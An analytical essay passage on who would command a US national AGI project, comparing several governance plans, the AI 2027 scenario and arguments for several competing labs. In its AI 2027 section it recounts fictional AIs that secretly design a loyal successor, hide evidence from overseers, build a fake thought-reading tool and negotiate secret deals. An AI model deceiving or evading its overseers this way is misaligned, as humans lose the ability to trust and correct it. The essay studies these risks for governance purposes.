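If a single department oversees the project, Harris and Harris think it will probably have to be the Department of Energy, with help from military and intelligence agencies. The department has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run a frontier AI project well day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the department to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the models and the integrity of the chain of command. The labs would build the system in a public-private partnership.

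This arrangement would leave many of the daily decisions to lab executives, at least one of whom Harris and Harris's interviewees distrusted. The executives' supervisor, the secretary of energy, would be the kind of political appointee Harris and Harris worry about. The secretary and the executives might restrain each other, but only if the secretary could stop the executives and they could lawfully refuse the secretary's orders. Harris and Harris don't set out either power. They conclude that the project must "put competent operators in charge" who can see all the relevant factors, which does little to answer their own warning that the right people won't be enough.

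Funding the project would also be difficult. Large technology companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and the authors expect a national project to cost significantly more each year. They doubt that Congress would appropriate that much without an alarming demonstration of what AI can do, and they think it would then be too late to build securely. They would therefore have private investors keep paying for better models and receive the profits from any models the project could safely sell. If the labs merged, each company's share might depend on its market value at the time, though they see a risk that the companies would manipulate the rules in their own favor. The government would pay for security, oversight, and research on control.

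The plan doesn't discuss how this division would affect Congress's power. If investors pay for the models and taxpayers pay for the overseers, a vote to cut the project's funding would affect the overseers first and might leave the models running. Harris and Harris also want "no-year" funding, which doesn't expire at the end of the fiscal year, so that budget disputes can't halt the work. They admit that Congress gives up some of its power when it grants such money. Aschenbrenner counted on the project's cost to involve Congress, but under this plan much of the money would come from investors seeking a return.

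One of their arguments might appeal to a president who disliked oversight. They think the United States could win allies by publicly committing to democratic control of its project, because a Chinese project could not credibly make the same promise. But allies would want evidence that the promise was real, and the secrecy the plan calls for would make that evidence hard to provide.

### A board that can stop a training run

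Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most specific plan. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. Her plan centers on a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers under an act of Congress.

Hastings-Woodhouse's main model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. That board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy may reject. She wants the AGI board's decisions to bind the project, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules bind power plants. She would choose members for their understanding of catastrophic AI risks. She suggests looking for them in independent research groups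 such as METR, which tests frontier models, because the project may already have drafted many of the labs' employees.

The board would vote before the project trained a model at a new scale, used that model in its own research, or gave it access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical staff would have to present evidence that the next step was safe. The supermajority rule would cover only the most consequential decisions, and a simple majority could approve minor or reversible ones. On a five-member board, a two-thirds rule would require four votes. After a presidential halt, the project would need the board's approval to resume training.

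Hastings-Woodhouse describes how board members are appointed but not how they are removed. A president who could remove them at will could dismiss opponents and leave a smaller board that voted as the president wanted, without waiting for the Senate to confirm anyone new. Her design would need a rule against this, and probably a minimum number of members for a valid vote.

The plan leaves a larger gap in oversight of how the finished system is used. She would confine the board to questions of technical safety to keep it from gathering too much power. Decisions about strategic use would belong to the "wider policy establishment" and a separate division for geopolitics, which in practice means the president and officials who answer to the president. The project might therefore need approval from four experts to train a model, but no approval from outside the executive branch to use it against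 a foreign enemy or a domestic opponent. She concedes that safety and strategy overlap. Some uses might come before the board because they required new access to systems or data, but its members would judge whether the step was technically safe, not whether its purpose was lawful. She explicitly leaves the wider danger of concentrated power outside her scope.

Her provisions for inspection are stronger. She suggests a special inspector general with expertise in AI, like those who oversaw spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction and the 2008 bank bailout. Inspectors general can examine an agency's records and subpoena information. If the project took the form of a defense contract, the Defense Department's existing inspector general could cover it too. The secretary of defense has to send that office's findings to Congress twice a year and publish them within 60 days, apart from material that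 would endanger national security. This would give Congress regular reports that the project's leaders didn't write, although the national security exception could exclude most of their contents.

Employees would also have a way to object. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews technical objections from staff, ideally with members from outside the objector's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse would copy this procedure and let objectors remain anonymous by having someone else represent them. She warns that the legal protection for people who use such channels is untested, and wants Congress to extend it explicitly to employees and contractors. For emergencies, she proposes an alert system like the one that carries urgent intelligence to the White House. A warning would reach the president and the project's oversight teams at the same time, so managers couldn't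 hold it back. She suggests that the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, run the system.

She also wants a detailed plan for an "internal coup", in which people inside the project try to seize power. The response might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Such a plan could work against a rogue director or a group of engineers, but not if the president is part of the coup, because the president commands the military that would intervene.

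### A project its analysts would rather avoid

Barnett and Scher examine a national project because they think the government may well attempt one. In their scenario, the United States races to build advanced AI and seeks unilateral control over AI development worldwide, perhaps through an overwhelming military advantage. One political reason they see for a government to merge the labs is that powerful AI in private hands could threaten the state's monopoly on violence.

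Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail, the last of which is a failure of governance. One example is an authoritarian power grab. They also include the opposite case, in which the United States has superintelligence but doesn't use it because people fear abuses of power, or because the steps needed to secure the world are too invasive to be politically possible. Harris and Harris object to checks mainly because they slow the project and make it harder to keep secret. Barnett and Scher's scenario raises the further problem that checks strong enough to stop a tyrant might also stop the project from doing what its supporters want it for. Anyone who designs the chain of command would have to decide which failure is worse.

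Barnett and Scher rate the risk of a harmful permanent outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship, as high for a national project and medium for each of the three alternatives they consider. These ratings are judgments, not calculations. They favor one of the alternatives, an international halt to frontier AI, but acknowledge that it has a version of the same problem, because it would require central control over computing power, which someone could abuse.

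Their question about leadership is a single line with no subquestions, though they include several on how the project could absorb its rivals. They qualify their question about public accountability with "if this is a goal."

Barnett and Scher also ask who should have the authority to abandon the race if the project's leaders found it too dangerous, and what chain of command would notice the danger in time. They ask how to give leaders an incentive to change course, since doing so might mean giving up power. This is a harder problem than a missing end date, because the people with the best information about the danger would also have the most to lose by acting on it. Barnett and Scher mention civilian advisers, public input and cautious leaders as possible ways to restrain the race, but they don't say who would choose those leaders.

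### The plans compared

In the table below, "specified" means the authors name a person, an office or a procedure. "Mentioned" means they raise the matter without settling it. For example, three of the four plans discuss how to protect model weights from thieves, but none says who inside the project would have custody of them. The last row is about how a finished system would be used.

| Question | The Commission | Harris and Harris | Hastings-Woodhouse | Barnett and Scher |
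|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leaders? | Absent | Mentioned | Specified for the board | Mentioned |
| Who dismisses them? | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| Who may approve or stop a training run? | Absent | Mentioned | Specified | Mentioned |
| Who holds the model weights? | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Whose instructions does the model put first? | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
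| Who outside the project may inspect it? | Absent | Mentioned | Specified | Mentioned |
| When does it end, and who decides? | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Who must agree before anyone uses the system? | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |

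## How the AI 2027 scenario hands control to a committee

Unlike these plans, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025, follows a national project to the day when someone has to tell a superintelligence what to do. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals and is racing a Chinese project called DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in charge through a small committee of executives and officials.

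### From a contract to a committee

The government first gains influence over OpenBrain as a customer. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts buying cyber work, data analysis and research from the company. The contract is flexible and avoids most procurement rules, and it carries the same DX rating that the U.S.-China Commission wanted for AI-related goods. AI 2027 says it specifies this kind of contract only to be concrete. By January 2027, about 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 government officials, all in the executive branch, know what the company's newest model can do.

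OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now." AI 2027 predicts that Congress and the courts will be too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to do so. In February 2027 a staffer gives the president a list of options up to full nationalization. Advisers from the technology industry talk him out of nationalizing OpenBrain, and he adds security requirements to the government's contract with the company instead. China steals the model anyway, and military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team.

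By May the contract requires a security clearance for anyone who works on the models, which lets officials decide who works on a training run, though they still can't order one. Some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their posts. So do people sympathetic to AI safety, because they might become whistleblowers. By August the government is wiretapping employees.

The White House also draws up a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

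In October someone leaks a memo to *The New York Times* warning that Agent-4, OpenBrain's latest model, may be working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House is worried about rogue AI, jobs and how powerful OpenBrain has become, so it expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. It considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea when employees protest. The protest resembles the one that helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI, but its success is odd because AI does nearly all of OpenBrain's research by October, and *AI 2027* states in its May section that losing staff would hurt the company only somewhat.

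The Defense Department and OpenBrain created the committee by amending their contract, so they could presumably abolish it the same way. Congress doesn't vote on the committee, and no statute fixes its members' terms or powers. China nationalizes its AI effort in the story, but OpenBrain still has shares to sell in 2028, when it is worth $10 trillion. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* therefore goes too far when it describes both governments as nationalizing their AI efforts. The American path is closer to the step-by-step pressure that Cheng and Katzke predicted in *Soft Nationalization*.

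### The ending in which nobody commands

The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two members changing sides would account for the difference. "AI 2027" doesn't identify the members on either side or explain what would happen in a 5–5 tie.

After the vote to continue, the committee keeps its formal authority. But Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 works out what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test, then falsely reports that the model's intentions are harmless. The committee is delighted and gives Agent-5 more autonomy. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the authorities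 almost always do what it recommends.

AI 2027's authors told Lawfare in an interview that nobody controlled the AIs in this ending. The committee members' powers over one another make no difference, because the evidence they vote on comes from the system they are supposed to oversee. Elections make no difference either, because AI 2027 describes December 2027, eleven months before the presidential election, as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

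China's project has a much simpler chain of command but fails in a similar way, because its AI doesn't obey. In mid-2026 the Communist Party's general secretary orders the nationalization of Chinese AI research, and the best researchers gradually merge into a collective led by DeepCent, which takes orders from Party leaders. In the slowdown ending, the leaders order it to adopt a quick method of aligning its model. Everyone present thinks the method will work, but it doesn't, and the model later betrays them in secret negotiations with its American counterpart.

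### The ending in which the committee commands

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 and builds a series of safer models, which erodes its lead over China. As the lead shrinks in November 2027, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Hastings-Woodhouse thought that federal powers might allow something similar, though lawyers dispute it. The AI Futures Project avoids the legal problem by having the rivals' chief executives cooperate. They accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they and many of their staff join the merged project. The executives get their places because they could have obstructed the merger, which is a poor reason to trust them with a superintelligence.

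The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. It adopts several rules:

- The full committee must sign off on any change to the model specification.
- The AIs must put orders that the committee has formally approved above orders from an individual project leader, and a leader's orders above everyone else's.
- The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
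- All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every conversation with the models, apart from consumers' conversations.

These rules specify whose instructions come first, which most of the plans leave open. They also leave individual leaders with a lot of power, because a single leader's order is enough on any matter the committee hasn't ruled on. Colleagues can find the order in the logs and vote to override it, but the AI may already have carried it out. The logs would also be far too long for humans to read. By February 2028 there are 400,000 copies of the current model, each thinking at 75 times human speed, so members would depend on AI assistants to tell them what their colleagues had been doing.

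The first safer models reason in readable English, which makes a secret loyalty hard to hide. This is the best protection against such a loyalty, but it lasts only about three months. The third model, Safer-3, returns to a more powerful design that humans can't read, and its developers rely on the second model to check it.

AI 2027 doesn't specify how members join or leave the committee. If the president can dismiss and replace the other officials at will, as he can with cabinet secretaries, he would control all of the officials' votes. The table shows how many executives he would then need to win over for different numbers of officials and executives, assuming that each member has one vote and a simple majority decides.

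| Executives | Officials, including the president | Votes needed | Executives the president needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

One or two people could therefore decide for a committee of as many as twenty. The specification might be better protected, because changing it requires "sign-off from the full Oversight Committee." If that means everyone must agree, a single executive could stop the president from rewriting the model's loyalties. If it means a vote of the whole committee, one or two people could still decide.

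On the largest decisions, the president seems to need even less support. In February 2028 he chooses to race China for an overwhelming advantage after "consulting" his advisers and the committee. That summer, the superintelligent Safer-4 secretly negotiates a settlement with its Chinese counterpart and reports the real terms to the White House, while the public hears about a more innocent decoy treaty. The AI that will enforce the settlement must put the settlement's terms above any later order or attempt at retraining, so even a unanimous committee couldn't make it break the deal.

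### What voters still decide

Americans elect a president in November 2028, more than a year after the committee takes charge. By March of that year, the committee has a model that could be the world's best campaign adviser, and its members support different candidates. They agree to give both major parties the same access, some out of idealism and others because they fear a colleague would expose them if they rigged the race. The committee therefore allows a mostly fair election.

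That fear of exposure depends on people who are willing to leak. A leaker prompted the committee's creation, but the clearance process had already pushed out some of the employees most likely to leak, and nobody outside the project has a right to read the logs.

Equal treatment of the candidates has limits too. In May 2028 the project releases a smaller version of Safer-4 with secret instructions to make the public feel better about AI. The vice president is running that year, and his administration built the system, so he would probably benefit even if his opponent had equally good speechwriting help.

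When voters ask who controls the AIs, the vice president describes the committee as a group of national security experts and technocrats, leaving out the company executives and the president. His opponent wants Congress to have control, but the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins easily. AI 2027 therefore doesn't show whether the president and his allies would give up their seats to a rival who won the election. No rule in the story requires them to, and the executives would keep their seats whoever won.

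### Power grabs and the authors' doubts

AI 2027 includes long notes on how someone might use the AIs to seize power. A few executives and security staff could train a secret loyalty into the AIs. Someone could also openly use a formal position. The president might claim command of military AIs as commander in chief. If the specification ranked a chief executive's orders first, he might tell the AIs to make their successors loyal to him. According to AI 2027, this last order probably wouldn't be illegal, so a model trained to obey the law might carry it out.

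AI 2027 also describes how the plotters would justify themselves. An executive would think he had to act before the president secured the AIs' personal loyalty. The president would think that nobody had voted for the chief executive. Each could treat the other's ambition as a reason to strike first, so a balance of power between them might not be stable.

The notes suggest training AIs to follow the law and stay out of constitutional crises, sharing some capabilities widely, and allowing the most powerful uses only when many people are watching. The committee's rule on future AIs is weaker because it bans only unapproved changes. If the members agreed, they could make the next model loyal only to them.

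In a closing note called "So who rules the future?", the AI Futures Project says the arrangement can't last. Either the committee gives up its power or it uses the AIs to end democracy, perhaps after some members purge others. On the hopeful path, the committee splits, so no faction has all the AIs on its side, and members who support democracy can alert Congress, which could then demand control. On the other path, members might cling to power out of ambition or fear that a superintelligent investigator would uncover their past crimes. The AI Futures Project finds both paths plausible and thinks the real struggle would probably be over by the end of 2028.

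AI 2027 doesn't recommend either of its endings. It endorses the vote to slow down but not many of the other choices, and it says the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about aligning AI. It describes that ending as a best guess at how people might muddle through, with help from luck and from "virtuous people winning power struggles," an admission that the committee's rules wouldn't be enough.

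### How far the story can be trusted

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles." If so, the committee's votes would hardly matter, because it would never have an obedient superintelligence to command.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts more of the scenario. But in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. This objection also applies to the committee, whose hold over Congress and the public depends on nobody else having comparable AI. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, expects several American labs to remain near the frontier. In that case the president would have to merge strong rivals, whose chief executives could demand much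 more than token payments and a committee seat.

One possible reply to Buterin's objection is that the committee in AI 2027 controls who gets access to advanced AI. AI 2027 concedes in a footnote that ordinary people would otherwise use cheap AI to find out who runs the country, and it counts a permanent ban on honest superintelligent AI as a way of subverting democracy. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest before the merger, while other companies still have their own models and chips.

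In *LessDoom*, Sergey criticizes AI 2027 for offering only two endings, which can leave readers thinking no others are possible, despite the disclaimers. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers five scenarios instead. They differ in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, so that policymakers can test a plan against each.

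Writing more scenarios would not show how likely a committee is to gain control. Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine. If a story needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. Mowshowitz fairly points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a scenario with no unlikely events would be even less likely. An improbable step is therefore a weak objection to the story, and vivid details are not evidence that the events will happen.

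The story is valuable because its order of events shows that a government could reach joint command of a superintelligence through contract changes, clearances and one negotiated merger, without ever voting to nationalize anything. Writing out the steps also reveals missing rules, such as how to break a tie or remove a member, that can be easy to miss in a list of principles. The authors have since named this method "scenario scrutiny," and Kokotajlo discussed it in a later interview with Lawfare.

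The dates matter less, but they affect who sits on the committee. The AI Futures Project noted in November 2025 that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI and that its median estimates were somewhat later. If the merger happened in 2029 or 2030, the president involved would be the winner of the 2028 election, and voters could have asked about the committee before it existed.

### The 2026 alternative

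In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a recommendation in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would keep developing AI under the deal. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an August interview with Kokotajlo, each country would regulate its own companies, and one aim is to keep unprecedented power out of a few hands. The introduction to that interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, says the earlier scenario ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. That is harsher than the original text, which left open whether the committee would give up control.

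Spreading power among governments creates the problem of how to settle disputes between them. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan has no good way to do this before the two countries start destroying each other's AI investments, and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis." The Oversight Committee had a smaller version of this problem because nobody had decided how to resolve a tie.

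A reader who commented on the group's announcement objected instead that the plan considers many possibilities, but not one in which the US government takes over the AI companies. The reader thinks a takeover would be an obvious promise for a presidential candidate when voters dislike the companies and Washington fears their power. The group's second scenario doesn't explain what would stop a president from taking command alone, though its first explained how officials might come to share command with the executives.

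## The case for keeping several projects

The AI Futures Project's second plan would let several companies keep developing AI, while most proposals for a national project would leave the United States with a single developer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the two arrangements. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote it as a rough research note and updated it in March 2025. Their best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. They hold that view loosely, and are most confident that nobody should be very sure centralization would be good.

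"Western" in the essay's title means American in practice, because most of Google DeepMind's data centers are in the United States and the authors expect no other serious developer outside China. A commenter objected that a government that decides who may train which models has already centralized AI. One of the authors replied that they count the organizations that train frontier models, so five labs under one strict regulator are still five projects. The distinction matters for control because a regulator that can forbid a training run can't necessarily use the finished model.

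### How one project concentrates power

A merger removes the rival labs whose engineers are best able to catch misconduct in a project. Those engineers understand the technology, and their employers gain if they expose a fault. The merged project would also take over its rivals' chips and researchers, and it would no longer have to convince customers that its models serve them rather than the developer. Davidson and Hadshar think a secret loyalty would probably be easier to hide when fewer independent experts are looking for one. They concede in a footnote that fierce competition could also make one easier to hide, by giving chief executives an excuse to skip the checks that would find it.

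A merger would also reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI. A lab with competitors has to sell good products quickly and cheaply or lose its customers, while a single project can keep its best system to itself. Courts, newspapers, opposition parties and foreign governments would then have to deal with a project whose AI was much better than theirs. One reader thought this mattered little, since people could wait a few more years for the benefits. The authors answered that they were worried a small group could use the imbalance of power during the wait to make its position permanent.

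Finally, a single project would have a closer relationship with the government. Davidson and Hadshar expect the government to work closely with AGI developers however many there are, but the president and other officials can attend to one project much more closely than to five. That project would gain more of the state's money, information and legal powers. It would also lose some independence, so a president and a lab that might have resisted each other would become partners.

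Keeping several projects doesn't change how many people must agree before someone uses a particular system. If five labs each have a chief executive who can give orders alone, one person still controls each system, and a president who wants help with something improper needs only one willing lab. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a case in which one lab's refusal didn't bind the others. After a dispute over safety limits, the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks.

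Rival labs can't veto an order as a board can, but they may notice its effects, and they have systems strong enough to help others resist. Davidson and Hadshar think this protection would last longer than rules inside a single project. A merged lab's charter could require it to sell access and limit its political spending, but its leaders could change those policies later. A lab with competitors sells access because it would otherwise go out of business. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no design that would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it had enough power.

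In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) worries more about what such power would do to the people who held it. The title refers to the ring in J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which lets its owner dominate others and corrupts anyone who tries to use it for good. Cotton-Barratt doesn't think AI is inherently evil. He deliberately wrote a one-sided essay because people who stand to gain power seldom look hard for reasons to refuse it.

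To explain why power corrupts, Cotton-Barratt argues that people behave well partly because others reward and punish them, and that someone with enough power no longer depends on those rewards. Subordinates hide bad news from the powerful, and people willing to act unethically to get power may be more likely to end up with it. Cotton-Barratt also objects to the power itself, even if those who hold it are kind. If one organization can overrule everyone, the rest of the world lives at its mercy, as a slave does under a benevolent master. He suggests that no one person in such an organization should have much control over who else holds power, and most obviously over who is dismissed.

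Cotton-Barratt thinks having several projects would relieve much of this worry, because they would compete to serve the rest of the world and could punish one another for bad behavior. But he warns that a small number of projects might collude. If three companies agreed to keep their best models private, the public would be about as dependent on them as it would be on a single company.

### Racing at home and with China

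Competing labs have a reason to hurry and may neglect safety as a result. A merger would end that competition within the United States, but Davidson and Hadshar think the safety gain could be small. Teams inside one organization can also race each other, and the government could regulate competing labs instead of merging them. Competition might improve safety, since labs would examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. They would also build safer products if customers wanted them and could tell which products were safer.

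So far, customers have not reliably chosen honest models over more capable ones. One reader wrote in the discussion in 2025 that several companies had released models that plainly lied, and that many users, including the reader, had switched to them because they were more capable. Davidson, who apparently wrote the reply, accepted the point and added that other conversations had made him more worried about racing. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that year similarly said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

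That August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had set out. The two companies had different models, so Anthropic's choice wasn't necessarily less careful. Still, OpenAI's caution did not lead Anthropic to stop. A single project could have made one decision for both models, though it might have decided to continue.

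The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a bigger lead can pause for longer without falling behind. With a four-month lead, the United States could spend three months testing a dangerous model and still finish first, but with a one-month lead, the same pause would put it two months behind. Pooling the country's chips might therefore reduce racing, because faster American development early on would leave more time to slow down later.

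Davidson and Hadshar list several ways merging the American projects could fail. China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan. The merged lab might be bureaucratic and less inventive. Leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause, however large their lead. Even the basic argument for merging assumes that leaders will act rationally and know how far ahead they are.

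Xavier O'Rourke expanded on the point about bureaucracy in a comment on another forum's posting of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* He argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and failed training runs, and that one project would probably be managed worse than the best of several competitors. He added that a badly run organization with ten times the budget might even make less progress than a well-run one. Hadshar tentatively agreed that a merger was more likely to slow development down, but said she might change her mind if the merged project had much more computing power.

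Slower development could be a reason to merge, because it would give researchers longer to learn how to control AI. One author called that position reasonable but didn't want a slowdown caused by incompetence, since people would need to be good at choosing the right safety work during the transition. A simpler argument for a single project is that the government would have to persuade only one set of leaders to stop it. Its researchers could also investigate a warning sign without falling behind a domestic rival. A regulator with power over all the labs could order a general pause too, but it would have to understand several secretive companies at once.

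### Protecting one set of weights or several

Merging AI labs into a single project might not make AGI more secure. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them, and Davidson and Hadshar agree that its weights would be harder to steal. But they think China would try harder and sooner to steal them, because a merger would signal that Washington considered AGI decisive and meant to dominate. A merged project might also be very large. If three labs with 100 employees each became a project with 1,000, a foreign intelligence service would have more than three times as many people to recruit or blackmail.

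One reader replied that several labs are only as secure as the weakest of them. In the reader's example, which uses invented numbers, a thief has a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. With three labs, the thief must divide the effort, so the chance falls to 33% for each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. To match the single project's 50%, each lab would have to reduce the thief's chance to about 21%.

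The calculation treats the three break-ins as independent, but the labs' defenses might have the same flaws. That would make it less likely that at least one lab loses its weights, but more likely that they all do. One of the authors also argued that several labs don't have to be as secure as a single lab, only secure enough for the danger their models pose. The author expected that the government could protect between two and five projects at the fourth and perhaps the fifth level of a standard five-level security scale. That is a guess about government competence, and the authors acknowledge in the essay that they aren't security experts.

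Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would have an unclear net effect on theft, though they think it is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. That weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that security is almost enough to justify a government project, because China's intelligence service is the thief he fears most.

### Whether a second project would pay

Some people favor starting a national project now because they think centralization is coming anyway and would go better if planned early. Davidson and Hadshar agree that centralization would be worth planning for if it were inevitable, but they don't think it is.

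One argument that a single project is inevitable is based on cost. As training becomes more expensive, fewer companies can afford it, and eventually there may be room for only one. The authors answer that a second project can pay for itself if total revenue is more than twice the cost of training. For example, if training AGI costs $100 billion and customers spend $250 billion on it after running costs, two projects that share the revenue equally would each receive $125 billion, which is $25 billion more than each spent on training.

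| Number of projects | Revenue for each | Profit or loss for each | Total spent on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 billion | $150 billion profit | $100 billion |
| 2 | $125 billion | $25 billion profit | $200 billion |
| 3 | $83 billion | $17 billion loss | $300 billion |

A second company would enter this market and a third would stay out. In general, the market has room for another project only if total revenue would cover the training costs of all of them. The second project duplicates $100 billion of spending, but the authors point out that markets aren't always efficient and that competition may produce enough innovation to justify the expense. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies.

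The table assumes that customers spend the same total amount however many sellers there are. A reader doubted this, because competing AI companies had already driven prices down to roughly the cost of running the models. If a second seller started a price war that cut total revenue from $250 billion to $150 billion, each seller would receive $75 billion and lose $25 billion. A cautious investor who foresaw this would not fund the second project. If competition always cut revenue by that proportion, a monopoly would have to earn more than $333 billion before a rival could expect to profit. But lower prices might also bring in many new customers, which would help the rival. The rule therefore works if revenue means what two competing sellers would earn together, not what one would earn alone.

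The same reader noticed that a monopoly would have more money for research, since it could charge high prices and pay researchers less once they had nowhere else to work. In the table, one project makes three times the combined profit of two. Harris and Harris propose that private investors pay for a national project. The higher profit would give those investors a financial reason to support the merger and oppose any later breakup.

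A second argument for inevitability is that an intelligence explosion will put one lab so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Davidson and Hadshar take this danger very seriously. They suggest having outsiders oversee how the leading lab trains and uses its models, and requiring the lab to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The lab might also have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. They think such measures could make total dominance very unlikely if the government carried them out well. But each measure requires the government to overrule the most powerful company in the world while it still can.

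Finally, the government might merge the labs for national security reasons. The authors reply that it can instead get heavily involved through contracts and partnerships. One reader expected the government to take control of AGI projects without merging them, because a merger would slow them down. Several labs would then survive as businesses but answer to the same officials, so they would lose much of their value as independent checks.

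### What would reverse the verdict

Davidson and Hadshar name seven ways their best guess could turn out to be wrong.

| They would reconsider if | What they think now |
|---|---|
| The government could secure one project but not several | They see no reason in principle why it couldn't secure several |
| Regulation could do little about racing between American labs | Regulation seems feasible, though difficult in such a new field |
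| China would speed up less than the United States after a merger | China would probably speed up as well |
| A single project could reliably sell access and prevent coups | They have seen no convincing design |
| AI takeover or the spread of world-ending weapons outweighed the danger of concentrated power | They doubt it but haven't modeled it |
| A very good single project were achievable, or only bad versions of several | This seems plausible |
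| Centralization were inevitable | They aren't convinced |

Their argument depends heavily on their view of AI takeover. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. If the risk is 8% and a merger would remove a quarter of it, the risk falls by two percentage points. The merger would then be a mistake if it raised the risk of an equally bad dictatorship by three points. If the risk of takeover is 60%, the same merger removes 15 points and looks much better.

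A higher estimate of the risk doesn't settle the matter by itself, because the authors doubt that a merger would remove a quarter of that risk. A merger could increase it by intensifying the race with China. But a higher estimate does mean asking first whether humans will control the AI at all, because, as one reader pointed out, it matters which humans control it only if humans do.

The authors also think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement is larger than the difference between the arrangements. Good versions of both need a competent government, either to run one project or to regulate several. A government that couldn't be trusted with a merger might not regulate well either.

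### Models that never go on sale

Davidson and Hadshar expected competition to keep advanced AI available to the public. But by late 2026, companies were holding back their best models even though their projects had not merged. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and some were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some employees wanted to stop training new ones.

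The gap was already affecting the outside world. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Three months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed Model 2, a system it used heavily for coding and generating data but did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell. Model 2 was noticeably better on many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier that year.

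These companies had competitors and strong commercial reasons to sell, but they held models back partly because release seemed dangerous. Competition can't get those models released without increasing the danger. A lab may also gain more by using its best model for its own research than by selling access to it. One author had argued similarly in the comments that a monopoly with a big lead could charge high prices for weaker models and use its best ones to stay ahead. Mills reports that some people see a solution in keeping frontier AI inside the companies and giving outsiders products built on it. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

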